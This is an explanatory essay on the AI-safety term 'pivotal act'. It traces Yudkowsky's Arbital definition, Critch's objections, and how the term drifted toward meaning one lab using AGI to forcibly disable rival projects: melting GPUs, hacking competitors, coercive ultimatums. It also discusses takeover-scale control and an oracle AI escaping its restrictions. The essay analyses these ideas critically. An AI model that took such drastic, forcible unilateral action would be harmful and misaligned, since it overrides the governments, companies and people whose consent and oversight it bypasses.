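# Pivotal acts, pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes: what the terms mean and where the debate over them was verbal

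## Why people began to speak of pivotal acts

In writing about the dangers of advanced AI, a "pivotal act" is roughly an action large enough to move humanity off a path that ends in catastrophe and onto a safer one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, explained the term in 2015 on the website Arbital. As it spread, some people took it to mean an attack by one AI developer on all the others, and some took it to mean anything that delays AI for a few years. In 2022 the researcher Andrew Critch argued against pivotal acts and proposed thinking about "pivotal outcomes" and "pivotal processes" instead. A long argument followed, much of it in comment threads, and its participants often meant different things by the same word.

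They did share a picture of what AI might do and why somebody would have to respond.

### AGI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that, unlike a chess program, can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a short statement of the pessimistic case, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, even though evolution never selected them for either. A machine with the same breadth of ability could do science and engineering, including the kinds needed to build weapons and better machines.

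Yudkowsky expects such a machine to surpass human ability, not stop at it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting disaster, he points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go is a favorable case because its rules are fixed and a program can play as many practice games as needed. The example is therefore good evidence that human skill is not an upper limit, but weaker evidence about how quickly a machine would surpass it in a field like chemistry, where experiments take time.

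Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, or at least to avoid disaster. Critch writes of aligning AGI with human values, while Yudkowsky asks for much less. He would accept an AGI that carries out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks present methods are not on course to deliver even that, mainly because engineers usually get hard things right by failing and trying again, and the first serious failure of a system strong enough to kill everyone would leave no chance to try again. Tests on weaker systems only partly solve this problem, since some faults may not appear until a system is already dangerous.

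Yudkowsky's low bar explains a good deal about the later argument. When he and his colleagues talk of using an AGI for a pivotal act, they picture a machine that its operators can just barely trust with a single job, not one wise enough to govern the world.

### The premises that both camps accept

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch set out an argument that he had heard, he wrote, from dozens of people. It starts from two premises:

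1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI builds a safe one, but allows AGI projects elsewhere to keep running, one of those projects will probably end up building an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction.

The argument concludes that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of all the other groups. Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. He also corrects the usual wording, "the group allows", to "the world allows".

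That correction matters because it changes who is failing to act. If the *group* allows the other projects to continue, the danger comes from something that one lab fails to do, and it is easy to conclude that the lab must do it. If the *world* allows them to continue, governments and rival companies are failing to act as well, and nothing in the premises implies that the lab in particular must fix this.

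As Critch states it, the claim about extinction is only that AGI *could* kill everyone. People can accept this and still reject Yudkowsky's view that on the present course it almost certainly will. That stronger view remains in dispute. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares maintain that if anyone builds AGI, everyone dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies, since age and illness will kill the people now alive within decades, and superintelligence might help them. Bostrom is arguing for accepting some risk in return for the benefits, which is consistent with the claim that AGI could kill everyone.

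The premise about other projects does more of the work, and it is less obvious. Why would a safe AGI in one place not be enough? Yudkowsky's answer in *AGI Ruin* runs through several steps:

- The chips that AI needs are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. By his estimate, two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too.
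- Over time, weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build AGI.
- If all the powerful actors agreed to hold back, they would postpone the deadline. They would not remove it unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth.
- A developer cannot escape the problem by building only weak, harmless systems. A sponge is harmless as well, he remarks, and owning one does not stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later.

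*Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a plain-language digest of the list, gives a simpler version of the core argument. Once anyone has made an AGI, even a well-behaved one, people can make more, and the later ones may not behave well. So somebody has to do something about the later ones, and Yudkowsky calls that action a pivotal act.

Critch granted the second premise without much argument, and a reader of his post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked him why. The reader suggested that the owners of a safe AGI could use it for defence, for example by deploying vaccines against engineered viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacks people, or helping rivals to reach agreements. They might also grow their lead peacefully, so that later, less careful projects would face a much stronger defender. On this view, the premise holds only if attack is far easier than defence. The reader conceded that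 a project that spends time on safety may lose its lead to one that does not, which weakens the objection.

The objection seems serious, and nothing in the premise answers it. But it does not divide the two camps, because Critch and Yudkowsky both believe that somebody must deal with the later projects. They disagree about who should do it and how.

### The acute risk period

Together, the premises describe what people in the debate call the acute risk period. It begins when some actor becomes able to build an AI that destroys humanity, and it lasts until something reliably prevents this.

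LessWrong's short wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the term more broadly, as the part of human history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, and counts nuclear war among the ways of doing so. On that definition, the period ends only when humanity has matured and spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. The narrower sense, limited to AI, is the one that matters for pivotal acts. In that sense, the period could end much sooner, even while nuclear weapons still exist, if something reliably stops people from building a lethal AI.

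Yudkowsky writes of a rival destroying the world in "six months or three years" if nobody prevents it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of some group working out how to build one, unless a pivotal act or process comes first. Both estimates of the time available are guesses, given without a calculation, but they explain why the people who hold them feel hurried and have little patience with measures that would take a generation.

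By December 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, had built its strategy around ending the acute risk period. MIRI reasoned that humanity would need a time of stability, in which it could think without time pressure, to choose a good long-run future well, and that it would have to end the acute risk period first. To do that, some actor would need a technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought the most likely source of one was an AGI with the bare minimum of abilities, used for a small number of concrete scientific and engineering tasks.

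Under this plan, the urgent task is to stop the world from being destroyed, and questions about what humanity ultimately wants can wait. MIRI did not claim that its route was the only one. A reader's post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, asked which other technologies might end the period and offered two guesses: whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and the enhancement of human intelligence.

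The idea also gives people a way to test any plan, by asking whether it would end the acute risk period. This is probably the best reason to have a term like "pivotal act". One participant in a June 2022 thread observed that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end that period, and that many would not do so even if they were all combined. Someone who doubts that a single act could end the danger can still apply the test to a programme of research or regulation.

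### Where the debate took place, and who took part

Nearly all of this happened on a few websites. LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning well. Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009 with his own earlier essays as its first content, according to a history of the site on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). The EA Forum is for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The two sites share many readers, and posts often appear on both.

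Arbital was meant to become a successor to Wikipedia. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates its serious writing on alignment to about 2015 to 2017 and lists Soares and Paul Christiano as contributors alongside Yudkowsky, who wrote about a quarter of a million words there. The platform never became popular, and its makers abandoned it in 2017. For years afterwards the site loaded slowly or not at all, so the definition of a pivotal act was hard to reach during the years when people argued most about the term. In 2025 the LessWrong team moved Arbital's public pages to their own site (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, 2025).

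Since 2024, MIRI has put policy and communications ahead of technical research. Readers associate it with the idea of a drastic act by one lab, but its stated aim is now to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Besides Yudkowsky, five people are important to this debate. Rob Bensinger works on communications at MIRI and defends the idea of pivotal acts. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is the chief critic of labs that intend to carry them out. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, pointed out to Critch that a lab with such plans would need staff who think like "villains". Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague on the alignment of complex systems, would rather the field dropped the term. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, wanted people to use the term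 as Yudkowsky had defined it or not at all.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Arbital carries a page that defines "pivotal act" |
| 11 November 2021 | MIRI publishes the first of a series of conversations about AGI between Yudkowsky and other researchers |
| November 2021 | Bensinger, with Yudkowsky's agreement, revises the Arbital page so that "pivotal" covers only good events |
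| 19 April 2022 | Critch publishes his first post, against the intention to carry out pivotal acts |
| 5 June 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong |
| By 13 June 2022 | Arnold publishes his post on what the term means |
| 17 June 2022 | Critch publishes his second post, on pivotal outcomes and processes |

In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), Arnold recalls that he began to hear people discuss the term only in 2020, and that it spread quickly once the conversations came out in 2021. MIRI (2021) describes the first of these as a lightly edited transcript of a chat that September between Yudkowsky and invitees, whom it left anonymous by default. Arnold thinks most people picked up the term from context and never read the page that defined it. This is only his impression, but he was well placed to form it, and the variety of later uses supports it.

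Critch's first post came out almost seven weeks before *AGI Ruin*, so it cannot be a reply to it. He was responding to talk he had heard in person, including half-joking remarks that some lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. In his second post, which does respond to *AGI Ruin*, he quotes the list at length, agrees with part of it, and says he is not entirely sure whether Yudkowsky meant to recommend that developers plan to burn other people's chips.

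A doubt of that kind is hard to settle while the central term is loosely defined. Someone who wrote in June 2022 that humanity needed a pivotal act might have meant that something had to improve the odds permanently, or that one company had to disable its competitors by force. An objection to the second claim may not apply to the first. We therefore have to establish what each party meant by its terms before asking what they still disagreed about.

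## "Pivotal act" as first defined: an action judged by its effect

Yudkowsky's definition came first, and it judges an action only by its effects. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The article also describes pivotal acts as good events that "upset the current gameboard", meaning they either settle a win or drastically raise the probability of one. A win is, roughly, a future in which life that began on Earth achieves most of the value it could.

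The billion-year standard excludes nearly everything that people ordinarily call important. Yudkowsky lists curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous conjecture in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market among the things that do not qualify. If an AI kills everybody ten years after cancer is cured, the cure makes no difference to the distant future. If humanity survives, it would presumably have found the cure eventually.

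### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Arbital labels "pivotal act" a guarded term. According to another Arbital article, *Guarded definition*, someone who expects others to stretch a concept reserves a word for its narrow core. Under this practice, everyone else should use the word only for that core. Extending it to doubtful cases without the agreement of the people who guarded it counts as "an unusually strong discourtesy". At least one reader refused to accept this rule.

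The article illustrates this with a dispute about natural selection. Alice says that everything happens within nature, so all selection is natural selection, including shoppers' choices in a supermarket. She concludes that an evolutionary biology programme should fund her study of shoppers. Bob and his colleagues, who want a term for things like birds breeding in the wild, switch to a narrower phrase, "ecologically natural selection". If Alice then argues that the new phrase also covers supermarkets, she commits the discourtesy.

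Yudkowsky worried about the effect of grants on the term "pivotal act". He imagines a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers money for "AI safety". Making something smarter than its makers safe is very hard, and a researcher who tries may produce no results. A paper on how robotic cars will put truck drivers out of work is much easier and sure to be finished. So the applicant has a motive to argue that the easier paper bears on human extinction. The applicant could say that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an arms race in AI.

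Yudkowsky does not try to refute this chain, because each step in it is possible. He replies that having *some* effect on humanity's long-run prospects is not the same as having a game-changing effect on them. He calls the argument a bait and switch, because the applicant raises the prospect of an AI that destroys everything and then turns to a problem only faintly connected to it. If "pivotal" covered such faint connections, nearly any respectable paper would qualify, and the funder would end up paying for work that universities would have done anyway.

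Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that the hard problem may be too hard, so that money spent on it achieves nothing. He answers that even then, the truck-driver paper would be a good use of the money only if nobody could find a more important problem that was neglected and within reach.

He also concedes that nobody would need the category if people could reliably estimate how much each project improves humanity's chances and compare the estimates. "Pivotal" is a rough qualitative substitute, meant to keep people honest where those numbers are missing. So "not pivotal" does not mean "not worth doing", though readers who haven't seen the argument about grants could easily think it does. Arnold had his own complaints about the definition, but he warned in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that anyone who argues with people around MIRI without having read the whole article may end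 up confused.

### The revision of November 2021

For its first six years, the word "pivotal" also covered disasters. The article originally used it for events that would make a large difference a billion years later, for better or worse, and the first example it listed was an AI that does not share human values taking over the universe.

Bensinger changed this on 16 November 2021. Yudkowsky had published a long conversation about alignment with the researcher Richard Ngo the day before, according to the *Pivotal Acts* list of posts on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Bensinger found the broad usage confusing. His answer to how hard pivotal acts tend to be would depend entirely on whether they included ways of destroying the world, since destroying it seemed to him drastically easier than saving it. He rarely needed a word for both. Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal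 achievement" for the good ones, but Bensinger did not see people using it much, and they would still be calling both kinds "pivotal".

With Yudkowsky's consent, he gave the article three separate terms:

- A *pivotal act* is now always good.
- An *existential catastrophe* is an event that makes a large negative difference a billion years later.
- An *astronomically significant event* is anything that belongs to either group.

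The article now marks "pivotal event" and "pivotal catastrophe" as obsolete.

Under Arbital's definition, it is a contradiction to say that somebody carried out a pivotal act and left the world worse off. They either attempted a pivotal act and failed, or wrongly thought their act was one. Because the term implies a good outcome, a critic who objects to pivotal acts, using the term neutrally for any drastic intervention with AGI, will sound to Bensinger as if they object to saving the world.

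The revision also dropped two phrases that had little to do with whether an event was good or bad. The first, "particularly the development of sufficiently advanced AIs", singled out AI. The second allowed an event to be pivotal because it changed the conditions under which humanity would later win or lose, even if it did not settle the outcome. One of the article's main examples still depends on a very similar idea.

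### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky applies the concept to the argument that companies will build voice-operated assistants instead of general AI because consumers want assistants. He answers that building assistants would not stop anyone from building general AI later, because research would continue and eventually produce something more powerful.

To make the point, he imagines someone dealing cards from a deck. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are disastrous ones, and all the other cards are lesser inventions, such as chess programs or systems that trade shares. The dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it. He then asks what various special cards would do.

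| Effect of the card | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|
| Nobody can ever draw an ace | Astronomically significant, though not necessarily good |
| The share of red among the remaining aces rises from 10% to 90% | Pivotal |
| The probability of a red ace rises from 50% to 51% | Highly desirable, but not pivotal |
| The dealing becomes 1% slower or 1% faster | Not astronomically significant |
| The deck gains or loses a card that is not an ace | Not astronomically significant |

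The first row shows how demanding the word "good" is. A card that permanently removes the aces saves humanity from the black ones, but it also removes the red ones and whatever good a benevolent superintelligence might have done. Yudkowsky's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, but he adds that in the nice case the prevention would be only temporary.

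If the dealing goes on until the first ace, a slower dealer postpones that ace but cannot change its colour, whether the dealer is 1% slower or 90% slower. Delay helps only if someone uses the time to change the deck. A commenter in the thread under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* similarly argued that holding back AGI for a few years can be a pivotal act if it comes with a second plan, such as one that is sure to succeed if humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Without a second plan, the delay has to last until the alignment problem is solved.

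The two rows about probability are harder to defend as a difference in kind. One card adds eighty percentage points to the chance of a good outcome and the other adds one. The article gives no figure at which a gain becomes pivotal, so it is unclear whether a card that adds twenty points would count. Kulveit complained in the same thread that the term creates an artificial break in the range of possible actions, and said he mostly did not share its underlying assumption that small changes fail to add up. He is right about the deck, where eighty cards worth one point each would together do as much as the single pivotal card. The support for a sharp line comes from the argument about grant applicants, who would claim a one-point card for every paper they wished to write.

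### One input among many

Nobody can calculate real-world odds as they can with a deck of cards, so Yudkowsky offers a second test that needs no figures. He observes that many strained arguments include a step where the thing in question contributes to "a large pool of goodness" that has many other sources, such as world economic growth or friendliness between nations. Anything that helps only by adding to such a pool will probably make little difference to whether humanity wins.

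Yudkowsky applies the test to two imaginary machines. The first comes from *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about making AI safe by restricting what it can do. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, which sounds safe to her. Bob replies that it is safe only to the extent that she can give it a stable goal of doing nothing else. As they consider ways the machine might escape its restrictions, Alice narrows her proposal until the machine may only produce proofs, from the standard axioms of set theory, of theorems that people have chosen in advance. Another program checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable.

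Such a machine might well be safe, but nobody in the dialogue can see how to save the world by learning that certain theorems have proofs. Its defenders could argue that it would speed up mathematics, which alignment research uses. But mathematics is a pool with many other contributors, and nothing about the oracle directs its help towards alignment in particular. Yudkowsky says that if someone thought of a spectacularly clever use for the machine, MIRI would reclassify it as a high priority.

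The second machine is an AI that carries out instructions but is not allowed to model human minds in detail. It can still do advanced engineering at the scale of molecules. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them on computers. They use the device on fifty researchers, who then think 10,000 times faster than before and can do a century of work in less than four days.

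Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal even though it would neither save the world nor destroy it, since the researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. The machine would give the fifty practically unlimited time, whereas without it they would be racing everybody else at the same speed, with no time to check their work. Humanity's best strategy would also be quite different after the upload. He thinks the upload could by itself make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly all of the possible value and one that achieves nearly none.

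Uploaded researchers would also add to a pool, because other people work on alignment too. Yudkowsky argues that the upload still qualifies as pivotal because the machine would produce the only uploads in the world, and their contribution would be so large and so unlike anyone else's that it would outweigh the rest. Adding to a pool is therefore only a warning sign, and the test depends on how large the contribution is relative to everything else in the pool.

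Whether an act is pivotal also depends on the actual state of the world. If ten other groups were about to upload their own researchers, the same feat with the same machine would change much less. Johannes C. Mayer (2023) makes this point about plans in general in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, and adds that people can misjudge whether a plan is pivotal.

### What the definition leaves open

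The definition doesn't specify how many people carry out a pivotal act. The word "act" suggests a single deed by a single agent, but Arbital uses "actions" and "events" interchangeably. Mayer argues that the suggestion has no logical force, because any series of steps can be given a single name. Uploading a human, for example, is a long project with many stages, but people speak of it as one thing. On his reading, small actions spread over a long time can together make up a pivotal act.

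He would even count publishing an article on alignment as a pivotal act, if it were so clear and so widely read that nobody who had absorbed it could build a misaligned AI by accident. The article's author would need only an internet connection, and no central authority would control anyone afterwards. In reply to a commenter, he added the assumption that none of the readers wants to build a misaligned AI on purpose. Such an article is unlikely to exist, but the example shows that an act can fit the definition without anybody seizing power.

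The definition does not require force or lawbreaking either, and it does not forbid them. Uploading fifty volunteers need not involve attacking anyone, though preventing every hostile superintelligence might well do so. For the latter, Yudkowsky hopes for methods that cause "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage". He mentions this as a feature of the nice case, so an act that did more damage could still qualify if its effect on the distant future remained large and good.

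The definition also doesn't specify how quickly the act must work. Yudkowsky's first example of a potential pivotal act is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest people without enhancement. If this were done by altering the genes of embryos, the children would take decades to grow up. Under the definition, that delay would matter only if AGI arrived first and the plan therefore failed to have the required effect.

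The same example shows that a pivotal act need not use AI, since Yudkowsky lists intelligence enhancement separately from the things that an AGI might do for its operators. Two other enhancement examples confirm that he judges an act by the size of its effect, not by the tool used. A very expensive method that adds the equivalent of five IQ points, and does not work reliably on people who are already very smart, does not qualify. A widely used gene therapy that brings everybody up to at least the equivalent of an IQ of 120 is borderline, as is a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

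People have nevertheless understood him to mean that a pivotal act must involve AI. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an entry in a collection of questions and answers on AI safety, Yudkowsky stresses that he meant acts involving powerful AI, so an attack by humans on a single AI lab would not count. The attack does fail Arbital's tests, but because the other labs would continue developing AI, whether or not the attackers had used it.

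The misunderstanding is natural, because Yudkowsky wanted the concept mainly for a question about designing AI. It is easy to make a perfectly safe AI that cannot do anything pivotal. His examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. But an AI that can do everything is extremely dangerous. So he asks whether there is a task that would be enough to change humanity's situation, and that an AI could be built to do without also being able to do various others, making it much safer. Someone who meets the term in that discussion will hear only about acts that an AGI performs, although the definition also covers other acts.

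### A billion years, or better odds

The article's two opening descriptions, the billion-year difference and the drastic rise in the probability of winning, do not cover the same actions. If the fifty uploaded researchers work for centuries of their own time and fail, and a misaligned AI then kills everyone, the Earth a billion years later is as empty as it would have been if nobody had scanned them. In that case, the upload drastically raised the odds of winning but made no large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky calls the upload pivotal while admitting that the researchers might not succeed.

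An action can also have a large effect without counting as pivotal. The card that raises the probability of a red ace from 50% to 51% turns a black ace into a red one in about one game in a hundred. In that game it changes the distant future as much as any card could, but Yudkowsky still denies that it is pivotal.

Reading the first description as a claim about the *expected* difference, the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability, does not fix it. The upload would then pass even if the researchers later failed, but so would the 51% card, because one per cent of everything that humanity might achieve in a billion years is still an enormous amount. Yudkowsky's examples are classified as he wants only if the criterion is a drastic rise in probability. The billion years then specify the outcome whose probability must rise.

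This reading is practical because people can estimate a probability before they act. But it doesn't put a number on "drastically", and readers have interpreted the word differently. Mayer sets a stricter standard than Arbital, requiring that a pivotal act save humanity with very high probability. His version of the upload, in which a single person runs a million times faster and can copy and edit his own mind, is meant to meet that standard. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that his fifty uploads would meet it.

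Even people who knew the article well could disagree on this point. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, a list of posts on the subject, includes one in which Thomas Cederborg argues that people could still be short of time even after an AI had stopped every rival project. He first wrote in the title that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy a lot of time. Wentworth, citing Arbital's definition, objected that something that does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Another reader, Martin Randall, replied by quoting the upload example, in which the researchers may fail, and Wentworth marked his agreement. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because since Bensinger's revision the term "pivotal act" had implied that the act was good, and he had not meant to claim that about launching his imaginary AI.

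## How the meaning of "pivotal act" shifted in use

As the term spread, people changed its meaning in two opposite directions. Some narrowed it to mean one company using its AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, though Yudkowsky had left open who acts and by what means. Others widened it to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years, dropping his requirement that the act drastically raise humanity's chances of a good future.

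### An example that people took for a plan

The narrowing probably began with an example. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what the first people to build AGI would need to use it for. Yudkowsky thought that, even if things went well, the period in which only a very few actors had AGI would last between three months and two years. After that, too many would have code that could destroy the world, so somebody would have to act before then. He knew of nothing people could do without AGI that would be enough. If there were such a thing, he said, they could do it right away.

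In that conversation, then, a pivotal act was something an AGI does for its operators. This followed from his view of what people can achieve on their own, not from the definition.

Yudkowsky's example was to build tiny self-copying machines that work in the open air and do nothing except melt all GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI. He said straight away that he did not plan to do this. Machines that have to cope with the whole outside world would take "tons and tons of alignment work", and he had in mind something that an AGI could do more safely. But he believed that any act powerful enough would fall outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people will discuss as respectable politics. He thought melting the GPUs showed roughly how powerful an act would need to be and how unacceptable it would sound. He could also honestly tell anyone who was outraged that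 he didn't intend to do it.

Ngo proposed a quite different pivotal act, having an AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky objected that this would require a more dangerous AI, one that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail. He did not object that the proposal involved no attack on anybody, so both were still using the term to include acts without force.

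Before the transcript came out, Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to present anything in it as his "main" idea or scenario, and to write instead that he had "sketched a hypothetical" in a conversation in September 2021. The note didn't help much. A page on Issa Rice's wiki defines "pivotal act", in what its writer calls a guess, as something that allows a single entity to take over the world, or to prevent others from taking it over or achieving AGI. Its first example is melting all GPUs, in Yudkowsky's words from the conversation. The writer also wonders whether destroying the world would count. This is only one reader, but we would expect guesses like this if Arnold is right that most people learned the term from context.

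Yudkowsky later gave another reason for using the example of burning all GPUs. In a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he wrote that he wanted to be frank that such things are scary, because proposals sound milder when people leave them vague. That is a fair reason to be specific, but people are likely to remember that the example was alarming and forget that it was meant to indicate a level of power.

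MIRI also had a gentler example to indicate the same thing, one that readers are unlikely to mistake for a proposed strategy. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, MIRI's researchers often speak of the "strawberry task", in which an AI has to produce two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level and then stop. An AI that could do this reliably, with no unwanted side effects, could plausibly carry out a pivotal act.

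### Shutting down every other project by force

By April 2022, some people advocated what Yudkowsky had disclaimed. Critch had met at least a dozen who were serious about it. When he pressed them, they said that AGI labs should of course shut down other AGI labs, and by force, because otherwise nobody would get it done. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* is therefore a reply to a position that people held, even if Yudkowsky, who coined the term, did not.

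Critch's target is a plan in which one institution, or an ally it picks later, uses AGI to close every rival AGI project by force. He counts a method as forcible if it breaks, or threatens to break, the norms of private property or public communication. He gives four kinds of example:

- hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data
- sending out tiny robots that find and destroy the hardware AI depends on, without directly harming any humans
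- generating mass media campaigns automatically, so that competitors are forced to close by legal means
- demonstrating that one could do any of these things, and then bargaining with competitors to shut down "or else".

This notion of force is broad. It doesn't require anyone to get hurt, and in the media campaign example even the final step is legal. A developer that bought out all its competitors without threatening any of them would presumably not be using force in this sense. Persuasion is harder to classify because Critch does not specify which communication norms a campaign has to violate. It is unclear whether he would say a lab was using force if its AGI wrote accurate articles arguing for a rival's closure.

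In places, Critch specifies that he is attacking one kind of pivotal act. He predicts a rough time for a team that plans a pivotal act "of the form" of forcibly shutting down all other projects, and he repeats that phrase when he turns to the arguments in favour. Elsewhere he writes of "invasive pivotal acts". These qualifications imply that some pivotal acts are not invasive. But the post's title and the headings of its first two parts omit them, as does the end, where he is glad that the successful labs do not seem to espouse the "pivotal act" philosophy. Someone who skimmed the post could conclude that Critch also opposes non-invasive pivotal acts, such as scanning the brains of fifty volunteers.

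Two months later, Critch dropped the limit himself. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* opens by recalling the earlier post's argument against intending a pivotal act, which Critch now describes as "a single, large world-changing act" that moves humanity onto a safer path. The new wording does not mention force, AGI or competitors. In April he had objected that a lab intending a pivotal act would frighten its rivals and behave rashly, an objection that depends a good deal on the rivals expecting an attack.

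Some of the people who disagreed with Critch also adopted the narrow sense. The blogger Scott Alexander commented that a good person who is in a position to take a pivotal act perhaps should take it. He then described being in that position as having the option to build an AI that could destroy all competing AI projects. In 2024, Cederborg cited this comment and several others as signs that people commonly used "pivotal act" as shorthand for shutting down the competition. He added that the commenters had challenged many parts of Critch's post but not, as far as he could see, this usage.

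### Why melting the GPUs would not be enough

One exchange in the same thread did test the standard example against the definition. A commenter said they had never understood what the lab was supposed to do *after* melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government on Earth would then regard the lab as an enemy. Unless the lab could defend itself against all their armies, the governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and go on as before, in a more hostile world.

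Wentworth replied that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act, because people would also have to be prevented from building new ones. He gave two examples, which he did not claim were realistic. An AGI might design machines that destroy GPUs and are extremely hard to eradicate, or it might produce propaganda that achieves the same end without angering governments.

The commenter thought this proved the point. If an act had to keep GPUs out of existence, the lab would more or less have to become a world government, and an AGI that could bring that about safely might be as hard to build as a fully aligned one. People would also work out how to make chips that the long-lived machines did not recognise as GPUs.

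Wentworth was right about the definition. In Yudkowsky's card analogy, destroying today's GPUs once would slow the dealer without changing the cards. It is less clear whether Yudkowsky's own version of the example fails, because his machines copy themselves in the open air and might still be around to melt the replacements. Most people have probably heard the example as "melt all GPUs", which leaves out the one feature that could make the effect last. In that form, the best-known example of a pivotal act does not meet the definition.

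Even machines that melted every future GPU would only give people time. The wide usage of "pivotal act" leaves out that people would still have to do something with that time.

### Any delay at all

In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Arnold complained that people were stretching the term to cover "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades". One reply was that a delay can still qualify if it comes with a second plan, such as one that needs only six years. This refines Arnold's point without rejecting it.

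The commenter who gave this example did not much like such plans. They preferred acts that let people delay for as long as they need, because the assumption that somebody will achieve something very novel within a fixed number of years often proves false. Another participant had raised the matter in person with people who used the term loosely. Those people had no second plan and seemed not to have realized that they needed one.

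The pivotal act that a third commenter most often thought of was to delay AGI by ten years and use that time to solve the alignment problem. They expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not so easy that OpenAI could solve it within its lead over everyone else, which they believed was roughly six months.

This is much better than a delay alone, since it comes with a reason to think the extra years would help. But the second half of the plan gives a goal but no method, and ten years is the kind of fixed estimate that the earlier commenter distrusted. Whether the plan describes a pivotal act depends on how likely researchers are to succeed in a decade. Someone who puts the chance at 80% will probably say it does, and someone who puts it at 2% will say it doesn't, even if they agree completely about what the term means.

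Wentworth and Cederborg also disagreed about how much time an act has to buy. After Randall answered Wentworth with the upload example, Cederborg made up a case in which the act buys hardly any time. A man called Dave launches a limited AI that permanently shuts down all competing projects. Without this AI, some other AI would almost certainly have killed everyone. For reasons unrelated to competitors, people must then launch a far more powerful AI very soon. They have little time to choose what that AI should aim at, and one of the options has a serious flaw that nobody has noticed.

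Cederborg expected many people to call Dave's launch a pivotal act, and it is one by Arbital's criterion, because it raises humanity's chances enormously. So the length of a delay doesn't settle whether causing it is a pivotal act. A few months may be enough if most of the danger has already passed, but even ten years may not be if nobody can use the time.

Some commenters on Arnold's post thought a better name could have prevented the shift in meaning. One suggested that Yudkowsky should have picked a duller, more literal name, such as "gigayear benefit", which nobody would be tempted to use for anything else. Another recommended acronyms, since people can't assume they already know what an unfamiliar one means. A third thought it was hopeless to try to keep the meaning of any jargon from shifting, and advised writers to say which meaning they intend when they first use a term.

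One reader followed Arnold's advice and opened the Arbital article, but soon gave up. This reader objected that a writer can't declare something a discourtesy when hardly anybody has heard of the rule, and found so many near-synonyms at once confusing. They decided to keep using "pivotal act" the way they heard other people use it. The term moved away from its definition because people learned its meaning this way.

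Cederborg ended up with the simplest solution, which was to leave the disputed term out of his title and describe what he meant. GreaterWrong lists the post under a title that begins "Shutting down all competing AI projects".

### Later definitions

Writers who have defined the term since 2022 have given it different meanings. Mayer's definition is the closest to Arbital's. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, he describes a pivotal act as one that takes humanity out of existential danger and into a position from which it can flourish. He is frustrated by people who hear the term and think of a dystopian scheme to take over the world with AGI. He writes that eating ten bananas in a minute would be a pivotal act if it prevented anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI.

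He concedes part of what those people fear. To make sure that nobody builds a misaligned AGI, somebody has to constrain what everybody else can do, and this takes a great deal of control over the world. He thinks the same is true of successful regulation, so people who prefer regulation have not avoided the problem. He expects most successful acts to need this control in practice, whereas the people he is complaining about treat it as part of what "pivotal act" means.

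*What are "pivotal acts"?* reports both the typical usage and Yudkowsky's. It describes the typical pivotal act as a unilateral action that uses powerful AI and has "the aim of significantly reducing existential risk from AI", usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. This usage combines the two shifts. It restricts the actor and the tool, but the intended effect need only be a significant reduction in risk. Because the effect only has to be intended, an attempt that failed, or even made things worse, could still be a pivotal act. Arbital's definition has excluded such attempts since Bensinger's revision.

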